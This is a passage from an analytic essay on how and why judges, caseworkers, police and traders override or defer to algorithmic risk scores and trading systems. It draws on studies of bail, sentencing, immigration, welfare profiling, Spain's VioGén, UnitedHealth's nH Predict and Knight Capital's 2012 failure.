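If the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame, its effect should have lasted as long as the protection did. Judges may have found that voters still blamed them for crimes by people they released, even when the legislature had recommended release. Or the new law may have held their attention for a while before they returned to their old habits. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in mid-2013, which makes the later years harder to interpret.

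### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's experience shows that judges can override a recommendation because they have a different aim. In July 2002 the state began scoring people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who faced jail or prison under its sentencing guidelines. It wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter to probation or, for some of those facing prison, a shorter term in jail. If an offender scored low enough, a box was ticked on the front of the judge's worksheet to recommend diversion.

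Stevenson and Doleac found that the box recommending diversion influenced judges. Offenders who just qualified for diversion were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases, and the overall incarceration rate did not fall. Judges apparently treated an empty box as advice against leniency, so they treated higher-scoring offenders more harshly, which cancelled out the more lenient treatment of others.

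Many of the overrides involved age. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, compared with 9 for having been in jail or prison five or more times. Judges were often lenient with offenders under 23 despite their high scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but reject the recommendation because they think someone so young deserves a lighter sentence. A study that counted only new crimes would record some of these overrides as mistakes, as can happen when doctors depart from a guideline to suit a patient.

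A second Virginia tool provides better evidence about blame. It scored sex offenders and could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the maximum recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with high scores. But after its introduction, people convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%.

Stevenson and Doleac think that low scores gave judges political protection. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Several judges told them that a mistaken release hurts a judge more than a needless jail term. A judge can point to a low score as a second opinion. Without one, a lenient sentence can endanger a judge's career. Voters removed the Californian judge Aaron Persky from office after he sentenced a Stanford student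 in 2016 to six months in jail for sexual assault.

Alternatively, the scores may have taught judges that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac consider this less likely because the tool ranked offenders without estimating their probability of reoffending. Sex offenders were only 3% of the people sentenced, so there is less evidence about this tool than about the other one.

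### Judges who ignore the score

Some judges pay no attention to risk scores. In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss reported on interviews with judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where judges largely ignored a new risk tool for sentencing. Pruss attributed this mainly to how the courts were organised, including local customs and problems in getting the information to judges. A judge who ignores a score isn't deciding whether to override it, so a high override rate in these courts would be weak evidence about whether judges are afraid to override the tool.

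Sino Esthappan's interviews with bail judges found that they used scores more selectively, citing a score when it supported what they wanted to do and giving it less weight when it did not. A judge who does this uses the score as protection without being influenced by it. Court records would still count the decision as following the recommendation, and so would overstate the software's effect.

### Override rates for lenient and harsh recommendations

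*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares override rates in bail, sentencing and immigration cases. The table combines these rates with the figures for Kentucky and for the mid-Atlantic city whose bail judges mostly did worse than an algorithm.

| Decision-makers | Override rate for lenient recommendations | Override rate for harsh recommendations |
|---|---|---|
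| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Median bail judge in Kentucky | about 63% | No such recommendation |
| Judges sentencing nonviolent offenders in Virginia | 57% | 27% |
| Immigration officers before June 2017 | well over half | almost zero |

The harsh recommendations in Virginia are the cases where the tool did not recommend diversion.

Albright's model predicts that judges will override lenient recommendations often and harsh ones rarely. Virginia and the immigration service fit this prediction, and the high rate in Kentucky is consistent with it. The mid-Atlantic city does not fit, because its judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

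Much of the difference depends on where the designers set the cut-off. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended releasing about 845 of every 1,000 defendants, close to the 830 or so whom judges released. Judges detained about 100 people whom the algorithm would have released and released about 84 whom it would have detained. These numbers are similar, but the override rates differ widely because the algorithm recommended release for about 845 people and detention for only about 155.

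Kentucky's legislature set a cut-off that was much more lenient than judges' existing practice. About 90% of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, but judges had previously been lenient in only about a third. Albright calculates that a recommendation in line with existing practice would have applied to scores below 4 instead of below 14. Many overrides were therefore inevitable unless judges became much more lenient. Because an override rate partly reflects how far a new policy departs from existing practice, comparing rates between courts cannot by itself show which judges are more afraid of blame.

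### Officials who answer to a supervisor

The immigration officers in the table work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people who face deportation. They use a risk tool much as bail judges do, but with less independence. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that an officer must give reasons for disagreeing with the tool, and a supervisor then makes the final decision.

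On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the software's option to recommend release. The software could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, and it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after the change and found that releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, although many more people were now receiving them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

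Hausman suggests that ICE officers almost never overrode recommendations to detain because they lacked independence, and knows of no court where judges were so compliant. Ordering a release takes effort, and that effort is wasted if a supervisor reverses the order. But ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk at the same time as it removed the release recommendation, so the removal may not account for the whole drop in releases.

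The officers may also have influenced the software. Koulish and Evans examined 33,413 cases from the New York area and found that officers began rejecting the tool's advice in February 2017, four months before ICE changed the tool. They argue that this dissent led to the change. An earlier study by Koulish (2019) of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 also found that officers' preferences explained changes to the tool. If an agency keeps adjusting its recommendations to match what its staff already do, the override rate will fall even though nobody has become more deferential.

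American pretrial officers, who calculate risk scores for the courts, can often override a recommendation before the judge sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial process, 48 of them in Virginia. Some officers routinely overrode release recommendations for people accused of rape, murder or child sexual abuse because they feared a public backlash.

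One officer recommended detention in rape cases so that a later crime could not "come back on" the pretrial office. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," the officer said. This moves the risk to the judge, who must reject a human official's advice in order to release the defendant. At another agency, prosecutors had blamed officers personally for following the software's recommendations, so the agency began printing a disclaimer on every report as an alternative to overriding the software.

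Not every override was defensive. One officer opposed releasing homeless heroin users because they might die of an overdose. The tool did not account for that danger because it predicted only new arrests and missed court dates. Jail was not necessarily the right response, and a different officer might have recommended release with drug treatment.

### Making it harder to depart from a recommendation

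Virginia tells its pretrial officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations. Riley found that some officers avoided the limit by writing comments to the court about aggravating or mitigating circumstances, which did not count as formal overrides. Another officer would change the answers about employment and drug use in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new result. A limit on overrides can therefore lower the recorded rate without reducing officers' influence, and it makes that influence harder to trace. The limit also counts correct and wrong overrides alike, so a careful officer who has reached it has a reason to leave the next error uncorrected.

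Virginia's judges face a different obstacle because they must justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines' recommended range. They have stayed within the guidelines in about 80% of cases since 2000, but they followed only 44% of recommendations for diversion. The way Virginia added the risk score to its guidelines may explain part of this gap. A recommendation for diversion widened the range of acceptable sentences without removing the original range, so a judge could still send a low-risk offender to prison without justifying it in writing.

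The comparison is only suggestive, because it is easier to stay within a broad range than to follow a specific recommendation. Many sentences also come from plea bargains that prosecutors negotiate. In 2009 Virginia's legislature, which appoints the state's judges, formally made compliance with the guidelines a factor in reappointing them, but the compliance rate stayed near 80%. Perhaps judges already assumed that legislators were tracking their compliance, or perhaps the threat was too weak to change their sentencing.

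Some Chinese courts use software that compares a judge's proposed sentence with past sentences in similar cases. If the difference is large, the software issues a warning, which may also go to the judge's superiors. The Supreme People's Court said in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place. The warnings are compatible with that rule because the judge can still impose the sentence, but they make an unusual sentence riskier for the judge, even when the case is unusual.

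In 2020, the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using software that suggests sentences for certain drug and rape offences. Magistrates there may also depart from its suggestions. For both systems, the important evidence would be how often judges abandon a sentence they had good reasons to impose, which a count of departures cannot show.

### Elections

The best evidence that blame affects judges comes from comparing the same judges at different times. Stevenson and Doleac note that 29 American states elect their trial judges, so a judge with complete authority over a case can still lose the job because of the decision.

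Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra deference did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

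An election changes the personal consequences of a judge's decision far more than it changes the evidence about a defendant, so it comes close to the ideal test of unwillingness, in which only the consequences change. The result could mean that judges came to trust the algorithm more or that they simply became harsher, since either change would lead them to follow more recommendations to detain. Harsher judges would probably also override more recommendations to release. In either case, judges who had been willing to override a recommendation to detain became less willing shortly before an election.

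Different incentives might produce the opposite behaviour. After New Jersey adopted risk assessment as part of a wider bail reform, its jail population fell sharply. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and that two successive governors supported the reform, so judges there had less reason to fear punishment for following a recommendation to release. But the reform changed much else about bail, and the method of appointment may explain only a small part of the fall.

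Fear of blame can therefore make a judge either more or less likely to override, depending on what the software recommends. A Kentucky judge who rejects a recommendation to release a defendant may be trying to avoid blame for freeing someone who goes on to commit a crime. A judge elsewhere who accepts a recommendation to detain a defendant just before an election may have the same motive.

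## Welfare offices, police forces, immigration services and insurers

Caseworkers, police officers and insurance staff answer to supervisors, who may be able to count how often their staff disagree with a system and discipline them for it. This makes pressure from an employer easier to see here than in the courts, where judges answer mainly to voters or legislators. Systems in Poland, Spain, Britain and the United States show several ways an organisation can discourage overrides without forbidding them. It is harder to prove that this discouragement is why staff agree with the system.

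### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

In 2014, Poland's public employment service, which ran job centres in almost 350 towns and cities, began sorting unemployed people into three profiles according to how close they seemed to finding work. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, a clerk entered eight facts at registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, and then interviewed the person at the computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to a list, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The software turned 24 pieces of data into a score, which determined the person's profile.

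The profile limited the help a person could apply for. Between 2% and 5% of people were in the first profile, for those likely to find a job soon. About two thirds were in the second, which received the most resources. Around 30% were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them. A clerk who accepted a mistaken assignment to the third profile could therefore cut someone off from support that would have helped.

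Clerks could override the software's choice, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. According to AlgorithmWatch, they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Only the fear is a form of unwillingness, and the statistics do not show how often clerks accepted the software's choice out of fear or because they agreed with it.

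Clerks also seem to have needed to justify changing a profile. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) draws on a 2014 report in which the labour ministry analysed the reasons for changes, so clerks must have recorded some. A clerk who accepted a profile could instead rely on the software's calculation.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found, from interviews, documents and statistics, that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it. Their reluctance varied with their circumstances. *How Context Matters*, a later mixed-methods study of the same system, sorts these circumstances into four groups: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. It argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting in which caseworkers supervise a system.

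The ministry's policy was to give staff the final say, but also to make job centres' decisions more uniform. A clerk who changed a profile used that final say but made decisions less uniform, and local managers decided which aim mattered more. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment.

The override rate also understates how much influence staff had. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe "invisible" practices by which clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. During the interview, the clerk chose which of the 22 obstacles best matched what the person had said. A clerk who thought someone belonged in the second profile could choose the answer more likely to produce it, and the log would then record agreement with the software. Some American pretrial officers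 similarly changed answers in borderline cases. This suggests that staff were willing to depart from the software's recommendations as long as nobody could see them doing it.

The system did not last long. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then proposed abolishing it by December 2019.

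### Spain's domestic-violence scores

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the relationship and the latest incident. Until 2025, the software used the answers to assign one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Higher levels brought more police protection. According to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas Foundation, 2022), officers could raise the level but not lower it, and they kept the software's level in about 95% of cases.

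Because of this rule, the 95% includes cases in which an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it. The other 5% were all increases. Officers had full authority to correct the software when it underestimated the danger, which is the more serious mistake.

The threshold model seems to predict that officers would use this authority often. If an officer leaves a level too low, a woman may die, whereas raising it unnecessarily takes up police time on extra protection that nobody can be sure was wasted. Wrongly accepting a low score is therefore the more visible mistake, just as wrongly accepting a recommendation to release a defendant is for a judge.

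Several reasons could explain why officers still raised so few scores. The score may protect them, because after a death an officer can point out that the official system rated the danger as low. Albright explains the Kentucky bail law in the same way. Raising a level also creates more work for the officer's own force. Or officers may have known little beyond what the questionnaire covered.

A *New York Times* investigation, *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024), describes cases in which the scores were too low. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police that her husband had beaten her. The VioGén software rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. By the time the article appeared, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with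 VioGén. A judicial review of 98 killings found that the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

These 55 women were 56% of the victims in the review, but women at the two lowest levels made up about 83% of active cases. On those figures, women at the three upper levels were nearly four times as likely to be killed, despite their extra protection. The comparison is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different periods, but it suggests that the scores contained useful information. Most of the deaths were among women at the two lowest levels because there were so many of them. The figures do not show in how many of the 55 cases an officer had doubted the score.

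In 2020, a Spanish court ordered the government to compensate the relatives of Stefany González Escarramán, whose husband killed her in 2016 after a police assessment failed to identify the danger. The state paid, not the officer, so a judgment like this gives the ministry a reason to improve the system but gives an individual officer much less reason to question a score.

In January 2025, the Interior Ministry introduced VioGén 2, which abolished the "negligible" risk level, so every woman in the system is now rated at least "low". This provides more protection without relying on an officer to disagree with the software, but it does not by itself help a woman whom the software wrongly rates as low-risk.

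### The Home Office's immigration tool

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to select people for enforcement action. It applies fixed rules to personal records, including nationality, health, past detention and criminal offences, and does not learn from data. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) reconstructs how staff use the tool. The document is a legal complaint by a campaign group, but much of its evidence comes from the Home Office's own manuals, which the ministry released in redacted form.

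When IPIC makes a recommendation, such as that someone on immigration bail is suitable for reporting digitally, a caseworker can accept it, reject it or, under some of the rules, put it on hold. Caseworkers must select a reason from a menu to reject a recommendation or put it on hold, but not to accept it.

This difference has a sensible purpose. According to the manual for preparing removals, the reasons help the Home Office find faults in its rules and data, and an accepted recommendation would reveal little about those. The burden is also small, because the menu includes "reason not listed" and any further explanation is then optional. The Home Office's evaluation found that staff chose that option disproportionately often, so the reasons were less useful for finding faults than intended.

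It is unclear whether accepting or rejecting a recommendation takes longer overall. After rejecting one, caseworkers must update other databases so that the tool does not select the same person again. The Home Office says accepting one also creates work, because nothing happens until staff enter the action in the main casework system.

For removals and digital reporting, caseworkers have five days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. Privacy International considers this another "design nudge" towards acceptance. The difference in deadlines is weaker evidence than the unequal demand for reasons, since staff might reject recommendations more freely knowing they have plenty of time to reconsider, and the Home Office has an ordinary administrative reason to act promptly on accepted cases. The instructions for digital reporting are more one-sided, because they tell staff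 to reverse an acceptance only if they have made a mistake but set no such condition for reversing a rejection.

The Home Office's reply to these criticisms appears in *Decision notice* (2024) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the United Kingdom. The Home Office told the ICO that managers set no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages staff to reject any recommendation they consider unsuitable. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account of the tool and ruled that the ministry could keep parts of the manuals secret. It did not rule on whether the human review satisfied data-protection law.

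Staff could still feel pressure to accept recommendations. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that "punishing targets" and backlogs encourage caseworkers to approve them without much thought. It gives no details of the targets, but its argument is compatible with the Home Office's statement. If an employer counts only how many cases each person completes, staff have a reason to choose the quicker option, even without a target for acceptances.

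Users with "manager" access, who are not necessarily more senior than other users, can also generate reports on all activity in the tool over periods of up to six months. Officials check a sample of decisions on recommended sanctions, such as denying someone access to benefits, and can overturn those decisions. Privacy International does not report that anyone has been disciplined for rejecting a recommendation.

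Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025, asking the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in this way or to make the practice comply with the law. Despite its headline, Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports only the complaint, not an investigation. Privacy International's page about the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome as of May 2026. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group published in October, included the tool among the AI systems that the government was testing or using.

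### An option missing from the menu

The complaint also covers a separate Home Office tool for reviewing people who wear GPS ankle tags while on immigration bail. The tool could recommend keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker, but it could not recommend ending the tracking. Government policy required caseworkers to consider whether tracking was still justified at all. To end it, they would have had to depart from the tool's recommendation, and the tool produced no standard form for doing so.

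The Home Office says that it used this tool for every quarterly review between 22 May and 14 August 2023. Privacy International reports that 0.9% of the 1,768 reviews, about 16, ended the tracking altogether. Reviewers may have had good reasons to continue in most other cases, since the tool was used for people facing deportation, for whom the law generally requires tracking. But the figure cannot show that reviewers seriously considered ending the tracking.

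Senior staff also checked the more lenient decision more closely. The training materials suggest that an authorising officer had to approve a move to the handheld tracker and could send the decision back to be changed. A caseworker who kept someone on an ankle tag received only a report with feedback. As in the American immigration service, the harsher decision was less work for junior staff.

The Home Office says it stopped using the tag tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved effort. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter in which the ministry referred to an automated recommendation in one person's case.

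### A target for length of care at an American insurer

The strongest reported pressure was at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. It managed care for older people on private Medicare plans who had left hospital. Its software, nH Predict, compared each patient with past patients to estimate how long they would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre.

That estimate is a prediction, so by itself it gives staff nothing to override. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), an investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that managers made it much more like an instruction. They told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, after an earlier target of 3%. Employees who missed the target could be disciplined or fired.

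A margin of 1% leaves almost no room for judgment. For a predicted stay of 20 days, it is less than five hours. If managers applied it to the average across a caseload, an employee with 50 such patients would have a margin of ten days. Extending one patient's stay by ten days would use all of it, and any further extension would require shortening another patient's stay. An extension would also move the employee equally far from the target whether it was justified or a mistake.

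UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict software decides what it will pay for. It describes the software as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and says that the company's coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. Even if so, such a target could still affect the decisions, because the staff subject to it helped manage the patients' care.

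Patients' families sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the tool had an error rate of 90%, based on how often patients won when they appealed a refusal of coverage, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which would provide little evidence about the other 99,800 refusals. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the tool's true error rate could be far below 90%. But many patients with good cases may have been too ill to appeal.

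In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed the families to continue arguing that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

### How each employer treats an override

The table compares the four main systems.

| | Rule for departing from the system | Who examines the decision | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
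| Polish job centres | Clerks apparently had to record a reason for changing a profile | Local supervisors, if someone questioned it | Staff feared repercussions |
| VioGén, until 2025 | Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it | Courts, in some cases where a woman died | The state compensated a victim's family |
| IPIC | Caseworkers must give a reason to reject a recommendation but not to accept it | Officials, who check samples of some types of decision | No reported discipline |
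| naviHealth | Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, according to STAT | Managers, who set the target | Discipline and possible dismissal, according to STAT |

naviHealth is the only one of these employers that reportedly threatened to punish staff for departing from the system, and the company disputes accounts of how the tool was used. There is evidence that staff in Poland were afraid, which could have affected their decisions even if no supervisor ever punished anyone. The Home Office's procedure is unequal, but there is no direct evidence that its staff were afraid.

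These pressures would also discourage different kinds of overrides. Having to pick a reason from a menu might deter a tired caseworker with a slight doubt, but is unlikely to deter one who has noticed that a file contains the wrong person's photograph. Fear of a supervisor could deter both, depending on how the supervisor treats well-supported disagreement. A strict numerical target would discourage even an override that everyone agreed was right. The Spanish rule prevents officers from lowering scores but doesn't make raising them any harder, so it cannot explain why they left so many low scores unchanged.

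None of these organisations is known to have required staff to explain why they accepted a recommendation. A supervisor would therefore have less to criticise when someone accepted a bad recommendation than when someone rejected a good one.

### Whether the tools were good enough to deserve agreement

High agreement between staff and a tool is desirable if the tool is accurate and the staff have little to add. If clerks at a job centre had good grounds to disagree with 1% of profiles, an override rate of 1% would be about right.

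The Polish evidence makes that unlikely. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. The state audit office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be assigned the third profile. Neither finding proves that the software misclassified people. Staff could have found a correct profile useless because they had nothing to offer the person, and the third profile was meant for people with serious difficulties. But local offices also used the same software in very different ways, which its quality cannot explain.

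Polish staff also could not easily learn which profiles were wrong. If someone in the third profile received little help and remained unemployed, this seemed to confirm the score, even if training would have led to a job. Bail judges face the same difficulty with the people they detain.

The naviHealth target could produce false confirmation more directly. Suppose the software predicts 17 days, the insurer stops paying on day 17, and the patient goes home because the family cannot afford more care. The records then show a perfect prediction, although the patient may have needed another week. A close match between predicted and actual stays would be evidence of accuracy only if staff and insurers had not used the prediction to decide when to end care.

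The Home Office's evaluation of IPIC noted that staff accepted a larger share of recommendations than under earlier systems. Privacy International treats this as a sign of the risk that staff will approve recommendations automatically, but better rules would also raise the acceptance rate. The group also sees evidence of superficial review in a law firm's check of its clients' files, where the mentions of IPIC concerned clear-cut cases, such as people who needed an emergency travel document to leave the country. The files would look like this if staff rejected recommendations only when they were nearly certain, but also if the tool was usually right except when it lacked an obvious fact.

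Privacy International notes that thousands of immigration records have had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A tool that relies on a faulty record could not catch such an error, but a caseworker who compares the tool's recommendation with other records could. To find out whether caseworkers do catch these errors, the Home Office would need to know what share of the recommendations based on faulty records they rejected.

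European courts have begun to treat very high agreement as legally important whatever its cause. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision, although a bank made the final choice about the loan, because a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of drivers flagged by its software for suspected fraud was little more than a "symbolic act". Uber had not shown that the reviewers had the necessary knowledge, and the drivers had no chance to give their side. Privacy International wants the ICO to apply the same reasoning to the Home Office. If it does, the ministry will need to show what its caseworkers examined before they agreed, which is difficult because the system prompts them for reasons only when they disagree.

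## Trading firms: when staff step in and when they do not

A Home Office caseworker has days to reconsider a decision on a recommendation. The fastest trading algorithms respond to a price change in millionths of a second, so nobody can approve each order before it reaches the market. Staff instead oversee these algorithms by changing their settings or stopping them. Both are overrides because they change or prevent trades the algorithm would otherwise have made.

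Published override rates for trading are scarce, and it is not obvious how to calculate one. If a trader switches off an algorithm for an hour, that could count as one override or as thousands, one for each order it would have sent. Much of the evidence comes from interviews, in which traders describe their own behaviour, and from official accident investigations, which cover only days when something went badly wrong. Also, most trading algorithms follow rules that people wrote, though some now learn their strategies from data.

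### Why traders try not to interfere

Borch and Lange (2017), in *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*, interviewed and observed people who run fully automated, high-speed trading algorithms, and read how-to books on the subject. The usual case for automation is that algorithms are more rational than human traders and less prone to emotional decisions. A trader who steps in on impulse brings back the weakness that the algorithm was supposed to remove. Borch and Lange found that traders struggle to keep their emotions from interfering with their algorithms, and try to do so through various forms of self-discipline.

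Interfering with a trading algorithm can lose money. Suppose an algorithm gains $100 on 52% of its trades and loses $100 on the rest, for an average profit of $4 a trade. After 100 trades, there is still about a 31% chance that it has lost money overall. For a faulty version that wins only 48% of its trades, the chance is about 62%. A loss after 100 trades is therefore only twice as likely if the algorithm is faulty, so a trader who began with a 1% suspicion of a fault should raise it to about 2% after seeing one. Someone who stops the algorithm after every such loss will usually be stopping one that works.

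Traders who hold back for this reason are responding to the algorithm's better performance, not necessarily to fear of blame. They have the same reason for restraint as the bail judges whose overrides mostly made decisions worse. But traders who habitually distrust their own unease could also dismiss justified doubts. Borch and Lange describe the ideal that traders try to live up to, but this description doesn't establish how often they succeed or how much money their restraint saves.

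### When traders stop an algorithm

The British government commissioned a study of the same industry a few years earlier. Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012), in *Structured interviews of computer-based traders*, report interviews with 14 senior people in late 2011. One said their firm called its traders "anti-traders" because their job was to wind down the firm's positions when a system failed or the market did not behave as expected. Another said that traders constantly adjusted the weight the algorithm gave each input.

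The interviewees gave two main reasons for stopping an algorithm. The first is that the market no longer fits the model. If a news event moves prices by 2% or 3%, a model built on past price movements may be unable to account for the news. One interviewee explained that the model's confidence in its forecasts then falls and it sells its holdings, so the software at that firm did some of the stopping itself. "When you don't know, you stay out," the interviewee said. The second reason is late data. An algorithm that receives old prices will trade on them as if they were current, so the firm has to shut it down.

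These accounts are compatible with the self-discipline that Borch and Lange describe. A trader can resist the urge to stop the algorithm after a bad morning, because a run of losses is weak evidence of a fault, and still stop it at once when the prices on the screen are a minute old. A failed data feed is strong evidence of a fault, and the algorithm may be unable to detect it.

Stopping an algorithm also demands less of a person than most overrides. A doctor who rejects a treatment must usually choose another one, but a trader can withdraw from the market without having a better forecast. Stopping usually costs the firm some profit. The faulty algorithm in the example above loses only $4 a trade on average, so a trader can wait for more evidence without losing much. A fault that sends out millions of unwanted orders is far more urgent. If a needless stop costs $100,000 and failing to stop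 such a fault costs $10 million, the firm should stop whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%.

A trader's incentives may differ from the firm's. A firm can estimate how much a stopped algorithm would have earned by running it against recorded prices, as firms already do to test new strategies, whereas nobody finds out when a judge detains someone harmless. The firm can therefore measure the loss from a needless stop and attribute it to a particular trader. That could make some traders hesitate to stop an algorithm, though 14 interviews cannot show how often it does.

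Traders also look to one another. In a crisis, one interviewee asked friends at banks whether people were still trading. This is a sensible way to gather information, but it could also lead firms to leave the market together, much as the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model copy one another's investments. If prices fell suddenly with no news to explain it, the same interviewee would normally assume someone had made a typing error and expect prices to recover.

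Some staff may also know too little to judge whether an algorithm has gone wrong. To protect trade secrets, one firm let each researcher see only part of its models, and only one or two people could see all of them. Beunza and colleagues approached more than 60 people to get 14 interviews, and trading has changed since 2011. Their findings are therefore better evidence of why traders stop algorithms than of how common each reason is.

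### Deciding in advance who can stop trading

Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, draw on 189 interviews from 2017 to 2020 and on visits to Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff. The firm's system uses machine learning to develop its own trading strategies. Like other such firms, Tyler Capital has a kill switch that immediately cancels all its outstanding orders.

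In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the undersea cables that carried the firm's high-speed connection to the United States. The trading system kept working normally because it ran on a server next to the exchange's computers near Chicago, but staff in London could no longer monitor its orders closely. An automatic alert started a procedure the firm had written beforehand, with the head of trading in charge. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool provided by the exchange, decided it was not good enough, and pressed the kill switch.

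Firms routinely press the kill switch when losses become excessive. Tyler Capital pressed it without any sign that the algorithm had made a mistake, because staff could no longer have spotted one quickly. The head of trading had to claim only that nobody could supervise the algorithm properly, not that their own decisions would be better than the algorithm's.

The connection returned about 12 hours later. Staff then reviewed the cause of the outage, its effect on the business and how well they had responded. Min and Borch do not describe how the firm treated the head of trading afterwards. But the outage prompted the review, so presumably the firm would have held one even if the head of trading had let the system run, and would have scrutinised a decision to continue as closely as a decision to stop.

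Tyler Capital also practised for failures. In 2018 it hired an American law firm to run a simulated disaster and then a mock legal case in which staff had to explain the firm's procedures. Limn's *Cool Trading*, an essay on automated markets, mentions a former technology chief at a high-speed trading firm who occasionally unplugged machines to see how staff would cope.

Tyler Capital is unusual. Min and Borch think it had prepared for failures more than most firms, and its managers may have let the researchers name it to set an example. Small trading firms often risk their owners' money, so the people who write the rules also bear the losses. Even this well-prepared firm took almost 30 minutes to press the switch. Min and Borch expect most firms would act much faster if the trading itself had failed.

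### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American broker, had no such procedure when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings. According to the SEC, the failure began in a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the system's eight servers. The eighth still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of that morning's orders activated it.

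The old code could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the old code. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

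Once trading began, senior staff noticed that one account was building up unusually large positions. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

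Knight's technology team then tried to find and fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse because those servers began to run the old code too. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The unread emails were a failure of attention, caused largely by Knight's design. After the market opened, the main problem was inability, because staff had poor information and no emergency instructions. They knew something was wrong and were willing to intervene, and they did, but they tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the trades. They could have disconnected the system without understanding the fault.

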